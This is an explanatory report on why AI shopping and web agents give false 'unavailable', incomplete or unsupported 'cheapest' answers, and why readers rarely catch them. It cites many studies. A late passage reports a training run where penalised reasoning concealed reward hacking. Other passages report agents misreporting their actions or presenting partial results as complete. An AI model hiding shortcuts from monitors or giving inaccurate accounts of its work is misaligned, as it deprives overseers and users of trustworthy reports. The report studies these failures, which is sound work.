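Restaurants sometimes turn agents away without saying whether a table is free. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants are struggling with automated booking requests. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026), a report on a small news site, describes a restaurant owner who told a bot never to call again, and reports that the booking platform Resy has banned bots. Neither report shows how often agents that are turned away then tell their users that the restaurant is full.

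### What agents do when a site fails

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested how temporary faults affect agents. A program placed between the agent and the website could delay a page, replace it with an error message or hold back its scripts. The website still worked, and a person would probably have reloaded the page.

They used three sets of tasks. WebArena and REAL have replicas of common types of site, and WebVoyager uses live ones. In the main experiment, all the agents ran on GPT-4o. After a network error, they tended to report at once that the task was infeasible. On WebArena, the average number of steps fell from 12.6 to 3.2. The researchers then repeated the test with an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table gives the share of tasks completed, in percent:

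| Tasks | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 |

On WebVoyager, adding one instruction recovered nearly all the lost tasks, so the agents had been giving up on tasks they could complete. The same instruction recovered less than half the loss on WebArena and none on REAL, where the difference between 4.5% and 3.6% is one task out of 112.

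Server errors reduced completion less. On WebVoyager, it fell only to 30%, because that agent's software sends it to Google when it meets an error. This helps the agent finish a general task, but an agent that checks stock this way may end up with another site's answer. Late scripts made almost no difference on the live sites. They had more effect on the replicas, where each delay mattered more because there are fewer scripts.

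GPT-4o is an old model, and newer agents may recover better without being told to refresh. The study also counted completed tasks, not false availability claims. "I could not complete this task" is an honest answer after a network error. It becomes a false claim if the agent, or a program that fills in the shopper's table, changes it to "not available".

### From "I did not find it" to "it does not exist"

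When an agent searches a shop for laptop 7 and finds nothing, the conclusion that the shop doesn't sell it depends on five premises:

1. The search ran, and the agent received the real results page.
2. The search covered the shop's whole range, with the right location and no leftover filters.
3. The search would have returned laptop 7 if the shop sold it.
4. The agent saw all the results and would have recognised laptop 7 among them.
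5. Laptop 7 was not among them.

The agent observes the fifth premise directly but often assumes the other four. The first is false if the page was blocked, the second if a filter was on, the third if the search depended on exact wording, and the fourth if the page had only half loaded. Even if all five are true, they cover only one shop, so to conclude that nobody sells laptop 7, the agent would need the same five premises to be true for every other shop.

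*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes when a missing item justifies the answer "no". If S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence, the evidence must cover S(E) completely and S(q) ⊆ S(E) must hold, meaning that the question falls entirely within the scope of the evidence. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown". For example, a complete list of the laptops in a shop's Graz branch can show that the branch doesn't have laptop 7, but not that the shop's website doesn't have it.

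One test of whether models follow this rule used 2,500 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair had the same question and listed facts, but only one had evidence that covered the whole question. With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" in 37.2% of the cases with insufficient evidence, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40.8% and Gemma-4-12B in 76.0%.

Explaining the rule reduced these errors for all three models. Telling Qwen to prefer "unknown" when in doubt lowered its false "no" answers further, from 26.9% to 13.0%. But it also raised the share of cases in which Qwen answered "unknown" although the evidence justified "no", from 13.2% to 30.6%.

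The models did worst when only the type of source implied that a list was incomplete. The best combination of model and prompt correctly answered "unknown" in 27.9% of these cases. Search results are often this type of source, because they rarely carry a warning that other products exist. The models were small and the examples were synthetic. In a second test with real conference proceedings, partial lists were again at least as hard as complete lists whose scope was too narrow, though the size of the problem varied widely.

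*Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated household whose rules let it conclude that an object is absent from a place only after it has inspected that place and received a complete list of its contents. Even then, it can't conclude that the object is nowhere else. The simulation always provides a complete list, but a shop's website doesn't always do so.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying what business agents may do, attaches one of four statuses to each piece of evidence. For the shopper's table, they could work like this:

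| Status | What happened | What the agent can report |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The page for 32 GB and the right postcode showed "Sold out" | "Sold out", with the place and time |
| Empty match | The search worked but returned nothing | "Not found in the shop's search", with the search terms |
| Lookup error | The shop blocked the page | "Could not check" |
| Stale | The agent has only last week's copy | "In stock last week, not checked since" |

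Under the method, a search that finds no match does not count as "no" by default, and neither does a lookup error. A search that finds no match can count as "no" only if the source covers enough to justify that conclusion.

Tests of agents should apply the same standard. In one task in *Fara-1.5* (2026), the agent must look for a room at the Legoland Hotel in California on fixed dates and say so if none is available. An agent that enters the wrong dates could report that there are no rooms and be right by chance. *GroundEval* (2026), which tests agents on company records, accepts a correct "no" only if the agent also looked in the places where the record should be.

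### How likely a missing item is to exist

Suppose that 70% of the items an agent looks for are really on sale, and that its search misses 20% of those. Out of 100 items, 70 are on sale. The search finds 56 of them and misses 14. It also finds none of the 30 that are not on sale. The agent therefore reports 44 items as not found, and 14 of them are on sale:

14 / 44 ≈ 0.32

So an item reported as not found still exists with probability 0.32, although the search misses only one existing item in five. In general, if a share p of the items exists and the search misses a share m of those, the probability is:

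pm / (pm + 1 − p)

This assumes that the search never finds an item that doesn't exist. The next table gives the result for other values:

| Share of items that exist | Search misses 5% | Misses 20% | Misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| 70% | 10% | 32% | 54% |
| 90% | 31% | 64% | 82% |

The last row is most relevant when the shopper has good reason to expect the item, for instance because a large shop sold the laptop last week. Even if the search misses only 5% of items, there is still a 31% chance that the laptop is there after the agent reports "not found". That report is much more convincing for an obscure model that few shops ever sold.

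A second search helps only if it can find items the first one missed. If it also misses 20% of existing items, independently of the first, and finds nothing, the chance that the item in the original example exists falls from 32% to 8.5%. If the agent repeats the search with the same filter on, the chance stays at 32%.

Agents may also react badly to a search that finds nothing useful. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers filtered the search results to remove every page that supported the right answer. All the agents tested then did worse than they had without searching. The researchers argue that a robust agent should discount uninformative results and keep a plausible answer from memory. But memory can't show whether laptop 7 is in stock today, so an agent that finds no useful stock information should report "unknown".

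### Testing "available" in the basket

Adding the item to the basket, which can confirm a price, is also the easiest way to test an "available" claim. The agent or the shopper selects the 32 GB version of the laptop, sets the quantity, enters the postcode and adds it to the basket. They then continue until the shop shows a delivery date, check that the basket still contains the right version, and stop before paying. This provides most of the details that "in stock" leaves out, because the shop has to respond to a specific order.

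For a laptop sold through a marketplace, the test should also confirm that the seller's own site offers it, since the marketplace may accept an order that the seller later cancels. For a hotel or flight, the test has to use the real dates and number of travellers and continue past the calendar to the payment page.

Passing the test is strong evidence of availability but doesn't guarantee a sale. Some shops check stock only when the customer pays, and another customer can buy the last laptop in the meantime. A shop may also ask for a login or full address before it shows a delivery date, and the agent shouldn't enter personal details without permission.

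Testing availability by adding an item to a basket can also have side effects. *Get In, Decide, Prove* never opened a basket because apparently harmless actions can reserve scarce stock, create customer records or trigger messages. This rarely matters for a mass-produced laptop, but an agent that holds the last two concert tickets to test availability may cause a false "sold out" for someone else. When stock is limited, it is better to run the test only when the user is ready to buy.

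### Testing "unavailable" with a known item

An agent can test its claim that an item is unavailable by running the same search for an item the shopper knows the shop sells. For example, if the agent can't find laptop 7, it can search for laptop 8, which the shopper can see on the shop's site, changing nothing else. If laptop 8 doesn't appear either, the fault is probably in the search or the page, and the agent should withdraw its claim about laptop 7.

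The earlier example shows how much the test helps. Suppose that 10% of searches fail completely, for example because of a block or a leftover filter, and that a working search misses one existing item in nine because of its wording. The overall miss rate is still 20%. If the known item appears, the search is working, and the chance that laptop 7 exists falls from 32% to about 21%. If it doesn't appear, the failed search for laptop 7 is no evidence either way, and the chance returns to 70%.

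The remaining 21% comes from problems that affect only laptop 7. Searching for the manufacturer's part number or looking through the shop's category page can reduce it. The known item should be as similar to laptop 7 as possible. If a filter hides everything over €1,000, a €700 laptop will still appear and the test will miss the problem, but a €1,200 laptop will reveal it.

If a hotel search shows no rooms, the agent can search again with the same number of guests for a date when the hotel is known to have rooms. If the site shows no rooms for that date either, the problem may be in the form. If it shows rooms, the form works, but the agent still has to check that it entered the right dates the first time.

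## Incomplete lists and unsupported "cheapest" claims

A list can mislead even if every row is correct, because other rows may be missing. Suppose the shopper asks the agent for every laptop with 32 GB of memory that a shop sells for under €1,100. The shop has ten, and the agent returns six, all with correct prices and specifications. Checking those six against the shop's pages would reveal no error. If the agent presents the list as complete, it implies that the shop sells no other matching laptops, and that claim needs the same premises as a "not found" claim.

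The claim "Laptop 7 is the cheapest" has a similar problem because it means that no other laptop costs less, so a single cheaper one would refute it. The product page for laptop 7 can confirm its price of €1,049, but supporting the claim requires the price of every other laptop or a reliable sort by price.

### Coverage, precision and recall

Coverage is the share of the relevant pages or items that the agent actually examined. Precision is the share of the rows in its report that belong there, and recall is the share of the rows that belong there that it reported. If the agent returns eight laptops, of which six qualify and two have only 16 GB, then:

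- precision = 6/8 = 75%
- recall = 6/10 = 60%

Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into one score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Here F1 is about 67%. The list of six correct laptops has a precision of 100%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 75%.

The shopper can measure precision by checking the rows in the report, but measuring recall requires knowing about all ten laptops. Coverage can be higher than recall, since an agent may see all ten but report only six.

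The scores also depend on what counts as a correct row. If each row has five cells and each cell has an independent 95% chance of being right, only 77% of rows are entirely right. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang et al., 2025) tested agents on 200 tasks that each required a full table, such as a list of all 533 Taylor Swift concerts between January 2010 and May 2025. A table failed if even one row was missing. The best system got the whole table right about 5% of the time, although scores for single cells could approach 80% with enough attempts. People working alone succeeded 20% of the time.

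A newer system, *SearchOS-V1* (2026), reached an F1 of 80.3% for cells and 56.5% for rows on the same benchmark. Its row recall was 55.8%, so on average more than two in five of the required rows were missing or contained an error.

### Stopping after the first results

Shops usually show long lists in parts. *ShopGym* (2026), which simulates online shops, describes a page that shows 24 products and a "Load more" button for the rest. If the shop has 64 laptops and the agent never presses the button, it sees 24 of them, or 37.5%. If the cheapest laptop is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the chance that the agent has seen it is also 37.5%.

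*EnvHarness* (2026) describes agents that finished without scrolling and missed the results further down. Others counted orders by hand over several pages and lost track, when they could have filtered by date and status. Early stopping also appears in *GTA* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine information from at least two pages. In 100 sampled failures, the agent missed a required page in 90 and answered from partial evidence in 40. Answers from partial evidence were especially common in comparisons and calculations, where one piece of evidence can seem sufficient.

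Sometimes the full list is too long for the model. *InfoSeeker* (2026) reports a run in which the user asked for every AMD Zen processor from 2017 to 2023, a list of hundreds of rows. The agent found the sources, but their text exceeded its limit of 272,000 tokens. It returned about 18 "representative" rows with a note on how to export the full list. The note made clear that the answer was incomplete, but the rows would become misleading if another program copied them into a spreadsheet without it.

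A fault in the site's software can also make a partial list look complete. Many services return a marker, called a cursor, that a program sends back to get the next page of results. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, requires an error message if the cursor has expired. If a service instead returns the first page again, an agent could conclude that there are no more results.

### A missing sort or filter

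If the agent sorts all 64 laptops from lowest price to highest, the first should be the cheapest, so the agent doesn't need to see the other 63. Seeing only 24 of the 64 in the shop's "featured" order would provide little evidence of which laptop is cheapest.

The sort has to use the price the shopper would pay. Some shops sort by each laptop's starting price, so a model that costs €899 with 16 GB and €1,199 with 32 GB comes before one that costs €1,049 with 32 GB. The sort price may also leave out delivery charges, and advertisements may appear above the cheapest result.

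*GEPA-Curator* (2026), a method for automatically improving agents' instructions, produced shopping instructions that tell the agent to use advanced search or sorting for large sets of results, because a conclusion from one or two pages may be false. They also warn that checking prices one by one will take too long.

An agent may instead rely on a shop's reputation. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) describes an agent looking for a children's shirt under $50. It had one excerpt from eBay and one from Walmart, neither with a price, and chose Walmart because of its "typical" pricing. That can't support a claim that Walmart's shirt is cheaper, though it may be a sensible way to decide which page to open first.

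### When details take extra steps

Comparing prices often requires details that the results page doesn't show. A 250 g packet of coffee for €4.50 costs less than a 500 g packet for €8, but it costs more per kilogram (€18 compared with €16). An agent that doesn't look up the weights can't tell which is better value.

Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested this with Tool-Lab, a simulated shop in which a model must request each detail separately. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, reports how often eight models chose the coffee with the lowest unit price. The researchers varied the wording of the goal and whether each request had a simulated cost of $10:

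| Goal | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and requests were costly, the models often didn't ask for the package weight or the cents in the price. Storing dollars and cents separately is artificial, so the researchers repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field. The models could still leave out the weight.

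The 29% doesn't necessarily show poor judgment, since few people would pay $10 to find a slightly cheaper packet of coffee. But a model that skips the request hasn't seen the weight, so it would be wrong to present its choice as the best value. Commercial assistants don't charge shoppers for each detail, but opening more pages takes time and fills the context window.

A specific goal reduced the effect of the cost from 60 percentage points to 11, so a shopper can ask for "the lowest total price with 32 GB, including delivery to Vienna" instead of "a good deal".

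Agents may skip details. In *AgenticShop* (2026), web agents often stopped before reaching a product page, although their instructions explicitly asked for links to the final products.

### More answers, but not better ones

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) introduces Parallel WebBench, a benchmark of tasks that require several facts, often from different pages of a site. The researchers trained WebExplorer-8B, a small open model, by rewarding good attempts, then tested it on 150 tasks it had not seen. The best version completed 96.0% of the tasks, up from 50.7% before training, but its element-wise F1, which gives credit for each correct part of an answer, rose only from 0.25 to 0.45.

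Completion only means that the agent gave a final answer in a readable format. Converting the percentages to numbers of tasks helps explain the gap:

| Result on 150 tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a final answer | 76 | 144 |
| Fully correct | 33 | 50 |
| Average F1, all tasks | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Average F1, answered tasks only | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The last row follows from the others if unanswered tasks scored zero. It suggests nearly all the improvement in F1 came from answering more often. The share of final answers that were fully correct fell from 43% to 35%. The trained agent probably also attempted harder tasks, so it may not have become worse at any particular task. But a user has less reason to assume its answers are complete.

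The training reward may have contributed to this, because it gave credit for correct formatting and use of tools as well as for correct facts. One answer scored zero for correctness but still earned a total reward of 0.8, more than giving no answer would have earned.

The researchers also counted early stops among the answers that were not fully correct. In an early stop, the agent used less than half of its 16 rounds and found less than 60% of the required elements. Early stops rose from 16 before training to 39 after it. In one task about Angry Birds animated series, the agent stopped after seven rounds with two of the seven items.

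Other answers lost information that the agent had found, an error the researchers call synthesis collapse. These cases rose from 8 to 18. In one, an agent had found different submission deadlines for different parts of a conference but reported 21 October 2001 for all eight. In the shopper's table, the same error might put one delivery date in every row.

A larger context window didn't solve these problems. Increasing it from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens raised completion to 99.3% but lowered F1 to 0.43. The trained agents typically used only seven or eight rounds, so they rarely ran out of chances to search. Their precision (0.41 to 0.44) was lower than their recall (0.51 to 0.53), so they added wrong elements as well as missing right ones.

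The model has only about 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1-mini judged its answers, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how today's leading agents perform. The difference between finishing a task and getting it right matters for other agents too, because any test that reports only completion can hide it.

### Comparing prices across shops

*WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner et al., 2025) tests "cheapest" claims more directly. It gives agents up to 50 steps per task in four simulated shops with 4,421 offers in total. On tasks that asked for the cheapest offer, the best agent, which used GPT-5.4, gave exactly the right answer 63% of the time, with 70% precision and 67% recall. On tasks that asked for all offers for a specific product or set of requirements, the best agent reached 90% precision and 80% recall.

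Letting the GPT-5.4 agent keep notes raised its success rate on the cheapest-offer tasks from 54% to 63%, probably because the agent has to remember prices from the first shop when it reaches the fourth. However, keeping notes made the same agent worse at finding specific products.

The same group's *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) separates offers that an agent never retrieved from those it retrieved but left out of its answer. More searching can help only with the first kind.

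An agent can see every product and still not choose the cheapest. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a screen of eight products. In one test, the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. With a price difference of 1%, GPT-4o failed more than 25% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 more than 63%. The instructions didn't tell the models to choose the cheapest product, and all three models are now old. But they had no good reason to pay more, and elsewhere in the study, a product's position on the page affected their choices.

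### Visa's test of 22 agents

An agent also has to identify the relevant products before it can choose the best one. In November 2026, Visa (2026) published a test of 22 AI models on 15 shopping scenarios, with three attempts at each. The models passed 57.2% of the attempts overall, while the best ones passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%.

In the test described in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), another AI agent played the shopper and mentioned only some of its needs. For example, it might not say at first that it wanted a television that works with a child's games console and has a 30-day return window. To pass, the model being tested had to discover every need through conversation and then correctly decide what to buy, or to buy nothing.

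The 57% also reflects whether agents asked about the user's needs, so it doesn't directly measure how often they misread pages or miss products. A model that bought a suitable television without asking about the console would still fail. The five models that uncovered the most needs passed 70.2% of the time, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4% of the time. This suggests that asking questions mattered a great deal.

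Visa reports that 54% of failed attempts still ended in a purchase. That is about 23% of all attempts. Some of those purchases may have suited the shopper by luck. Shoppers can avoid part of this problem by listing their requirements at the start.

### Cheap checks for lists

The quickest check is to compare the number of rows with the site's own result count. On the page *ShopGym* describes, the count is next to the title. If the shop shows 64 laptops and the agent's list has 24, the agent probably never pressed "Load more". The count has to come from a search with the same filters. Some sites count each colour or memory size separately, so a difference doesn't always mean rows are missing. The list can also be wrong when the numbers match, since a list of ten laptops could include four that don't qualify and omit four that do.

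The shopper should also ask the agent for the filters and sort order it used and the address of the results page. An agent may report a filter it never applied, but many sites include these settings in the address, so the shopper can open the link to check. *WebRetriever* (2026) tells its graders to check addresses and network requests for this reason. For a "cheapest" claim, it requires a sort or another unambiguous way of finding the lowest price. An agent that has neither can still make a narrower claim, such as "the cheapest of the 24 laptops I checked, before delivery".

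The known-item test for "unavailable" claims also works for lists. If the list has recall R and the shopper looks for k laptops that should be on it, the chance that at least one is missing is about:

1 − R^k

| Recall of the list | One known laptop | Three known laptops |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 62.5% | 95% |
| 60% | 40% | 78% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% |

The check is good at exposing large gaps in a list but often misses small ones. The formula also assumes that the known laptops are no more likely to be on the list than other laptops. Shoppers tend to know popular models, which shops often show first, so a less popular laptop from near the end of the results makes a better test.

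## Why readers miss these errors

A reader who compared all 100 cells with the right pages would catch most of the errors described so far. Few people do this, and five explanations are common:

- Wrong values are usually plausible.
- Right and wrong cells have the same format and tone.
- Nothing in the report signals an error.
- Most cells are right, so readers pay less attention.
- Checking a value can take as long as finding it.

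### Wrong values that look right

When a model fills a gap from memory, it tends to produce a typical value, such as 11 hours for a laptop battery. Misread and stale prices are plausible because they are real prices for another configuration or an earlier date.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a web agent that lists its steps and keeps screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, in six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three found the correct answer.

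Readers do notice values that look odd. Four participants checked the agent's work only if something in the result seemed unlikely. Like a range check, that habit would probably miss a price of €899 for a laptop that costs €1,049. It also requires readers to know what a normal value would be, and people often ask an agent because they don't know.

### The same format for every cell

A figure such as "11 hours" looks the same whether the agent copied it from the manufacturer's page or made it up. In a chat, the model can add "about" or "I couldn't confirm this", but tables often leave out such remarks.

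A friendly tone can make a wrong answer more convincing. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose first answer was wrong on three of the questions. Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis and friendly phrases. When the answer was wrong, people agreed with the friendly version more often.

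Links don't reliably separate supported values from invented ones. In Tripathi's shopping test, every run with web search contained wrong prices that had links. Yet people tend to trust an answer more if it has a link, even an irrelevant one. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had taken them at random from other people's questions, though relevant citations raised it more. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, also found that links and citations raised trust even when they were incorrect or hallucinated.

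### How often people open the links

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary with links to its sources. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the type of question and differences between people, but an observational study can't prove that the summaries caused it.

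Many of those searches were probably trivial, and a shopper about to spend €1,000 has more reason to check. But click rates were also low when researchers asked people to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students evaluate answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

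In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that included them (9.8%). They had less trust in the answers they checked, but the data can't show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already had doubts.

Click rates on citations miss people who check answers in other ways. Yazan and colleagues put a web search button next to their chatbot and recorded which pages participants opened. Excluding AI tools, the chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of those pages. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none, depending mainly on attitudes such as how much they already trusted chatbots. Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict more correct answers, perhaps because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results.

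### What a link leaves out

A link may not open the page as the agent saw it. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, point out that if an agent filtered a page by location and sorted it by price, a reader who follows the link may see it without those settings. The reader then has to repeat the agent's steps to check the answer.

The link for laptop 7 might open on the 16 GB version, with today's price and delivery to another country. A reader who sees €899 there may think the agent was wrong to report €1,049 for 32 GB, even if that price was correct. If the agent wrongly reported €899 for 32 GB, the page will seem to confirm it, which is worse because the reader now has a reason to trust the wrong price.

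Links are even weaker support for claims about a whole list, because they leave out any relevant pages the agent never opened. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. An evidence record, which stores the quoted text, capture time and page settings with each claim, gives a reader more evidence to check than a link does.

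### The agent's own account

An agent often can't warn the reader about a wrong value, because the value reaches the model in the same form as a correct one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes tests in which researchers corrupted the results that tools returned to agents. Even on questions that the agents could answer correctly without tools, they often adopted the corrupted result:

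| Source of the corrupted result | Correct answers overridden |
|---|---|
| A second agent's report on a long document | 91.9% |
| A search tool | 47.3% |
| A program that does calculations | 21.4% |

The document test resembles a fetch tool in which a small model reads the page and reports to the main model. In these tests, the agents' own knowledge could have made them suspicious. An agent looking up a laptop's price should normally trust the page over its memory, so it has even less reason to question a wrong figure.

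Many agents show a log or summary of their steps, but it can be wrong too. In another of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, a participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed all three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

An accurate summary of an agent's steps can also give false reassurance. "Opened the shop's page and read the price table" would be true even if the agent had read the wrong column. In the team's second study, 12 people judged answers from finished tasks, and several accepted wrong ones because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two formats were tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the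 gap.

Some systems also show the reasoning that a model writes between steps. Training can change this written reasoning without making the model's behaviour more honest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run that penalized a model's written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

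During the run, terms related to reward hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of it appeared 26% more often in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop.

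This was one small run, not part of any production model, and it concerned shortcuts in training, not wrong prices. Even at the end, the reasoning mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so searching the reasoning for admissions is worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent asked to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia. Its reasoning included "Answering using domain knowledge", which is strong evidence that it took the answer from memory. When the reasoning doesn't mention a guess, that is much weaker evidence that the agent didn't make one.

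### When most cells are right

If each cell is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance that a table with n cells has no errors is pⁿ. For the shopper's 100 cells at 98% accuracy, this is 0.98^100, or about 13%. On average, only two cells are wrong, but 87% of such tables contain at least one error. The next table gives the chance of no errors for other values:

| Accuracy per cell | 5 cells (one row) | 20 cells (one column) | 100 cells |
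|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If two of the 100 cells are wrong and the shopper checks cells in random order, the shopper needs about 34 checks on average to find the first error, and many people would stop long before that.

Real errors often come in clusters. An agent that opens the page for last year's laptop may get the whole row wrong, and one that reads prices without VAT may get the whole column wrong. Suppose that 2% of cells are still wrong on average, but each error affects a whole row, a whole column or the entire table:

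| How errors occur | Chance of no errors | Average wrong cells in a table with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 13% | 2.3 |
| In whole rows of 5 | 67% | 6 |
| In whole columns of 20 | 90% | 21 |
| In the entire table | 98% | 100 |

When errors cluster, fewer tables contain them, but those that do are much worse. The errors can also be harder to notice. If all 20 prices exclude VAT, none of them stands out, and if all the values describe last year's laptop, they are consistent with each other. But checking any one of the 20 prices would reveal the problem with the whole column.

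Clustered errors can also create misplaced trust. If errors affect whole columns, the chance that five tables in a row have no errors is about 60%, compared with about 1 in 24,000 if errors are independent. A shopper who carefully checks five tables and finds nothing wrong may stop checking, even though the sixth could have 20 wrong prices.

People may check less when an agent is usually right, but the studies above contain little direct evidence for this. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, some participants never checked, even though the chatbot's first answer was wrong about half the time. High accuracy can't explain that, although the participants may not have known how often the chatbot was wrong.

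Agents are improving, so there are fewer errors to catch. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier models had answered badly, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so they had to write five of their six questions themselves. They chose questions where sources conflict or details are easy to miss. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That should reduce invented values, but a model can misread a table without cheating. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (March 2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, still described web agents as far from human reliability on long, realistic tasks.

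Improving an agent's accuracy also helps less if readers become less careful. Suppose accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, but readers check less and catch only 20% of the errors instead of 70%. In a table of 100 cells, they would now miss 1.6 errors on average, up from 1.5.

### The time it takes to check

To check every value for 20 laptops, the shopper has to open 20 product pages, which is most of the work of making the table by hand. Checking is much quicker when most of the agent's work was searching. If the agent looked through 50 shops to find one that sells laptop 7, the shopper needs to open only that shop's page. But to check that no other shop sells it, or that none is cheaper, the shopper would have to repeat the search.

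People who regularly supervise agents also look for shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, who found agent-written code hard to review. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A shopper who checks only that the prices add up takes a similar shortcut.

An agent's log contains more detail than a link, but most of it doesn't help with checking. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 trajectories from two benchmarks of realistic web tasks. Two researchers labelled each step by whether a person would need it to trace or verify the answer. They counted steps such as those that set a filter or showed a fact behind the answer, but not failed attempts or blocked pages. On average, an agent took 12.3 steps and visited 5.2 pages, but only 3.1 steps (25%) and 2.2 pages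 (42%) contained evidence for the answer.

Their tool, HANSEL, tries to find those pages automatically. It works in four stages:

1. It converts the log into a standard list of steps, each with the agent's observation, reasoning, action and web address.
2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page visit.
3. It gives GPT-5.4 the task, the agent's answer and the grouped steps. The model selects the pages that led to the answer and the passages or settings to highlight, leaving out abandoned plans and blocked pages.
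4. It opens the selected pages in a built-in browser, repeats the agent's clicks, searches and filters, and highlights the evidence in red.

The user can then change a setting on the page. If the agent searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, for example, the user can correct the location and keep the other filters. Because the pages are live, they may show a newer price than the one the agent read.

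HANSEL selected 227 of the 497 pages in the trajectories. About 182 of those contained evidence (80.2% precision), and it missed about 29 other pages that did (86.3% recall). The missed pages matter more than the roughly 45 selected without evidence, because an error could be on one of them. Sometimes the model also treated reasoning as page content and selected a passage that wasn't visible on the page.

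The researchers then tested HANSEL with 14 people. Each person checked eight answers, four of them wrong, and submitted what they believed was the correct answer. For half the tasks they used HANSEL, and for the other half an ordinary chat interface with source links. Both included the agent's step-by-step log.

| Result | Ordinary links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, correct submissions only | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
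| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Correct when the agent was right | 89% (25 of 28) | 96% (27 of 28) |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 61% (17 of 28) | 68% (19 of 28) |
| Correct overall | 75% (42 of 56) | 82% (46 of 56) |

The improvements in time and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer in only two more trials with HANSEL than with ordinary links. Some of the other participants may have noticed the error without finding the right answer, so the 61% and 68% don't show exactly how often people spotted a mistake.

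The recordings help explain why HANSEL was faster. With ordinary links, participants often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser. In trials that ended with a correct submission, they never left the interface in half of the HANSEL trials, compared with 2 of 42 trials with ordinary links. But some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, without checking that it had done them correctly.

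Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar pattern in their third study. They added highlights, direct links, and lists of requirements and assumptions to the log, and tested the new interface with 12 people. The average time people took to reject a wrong answer fell from 271 to 230 seconds. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. People's confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

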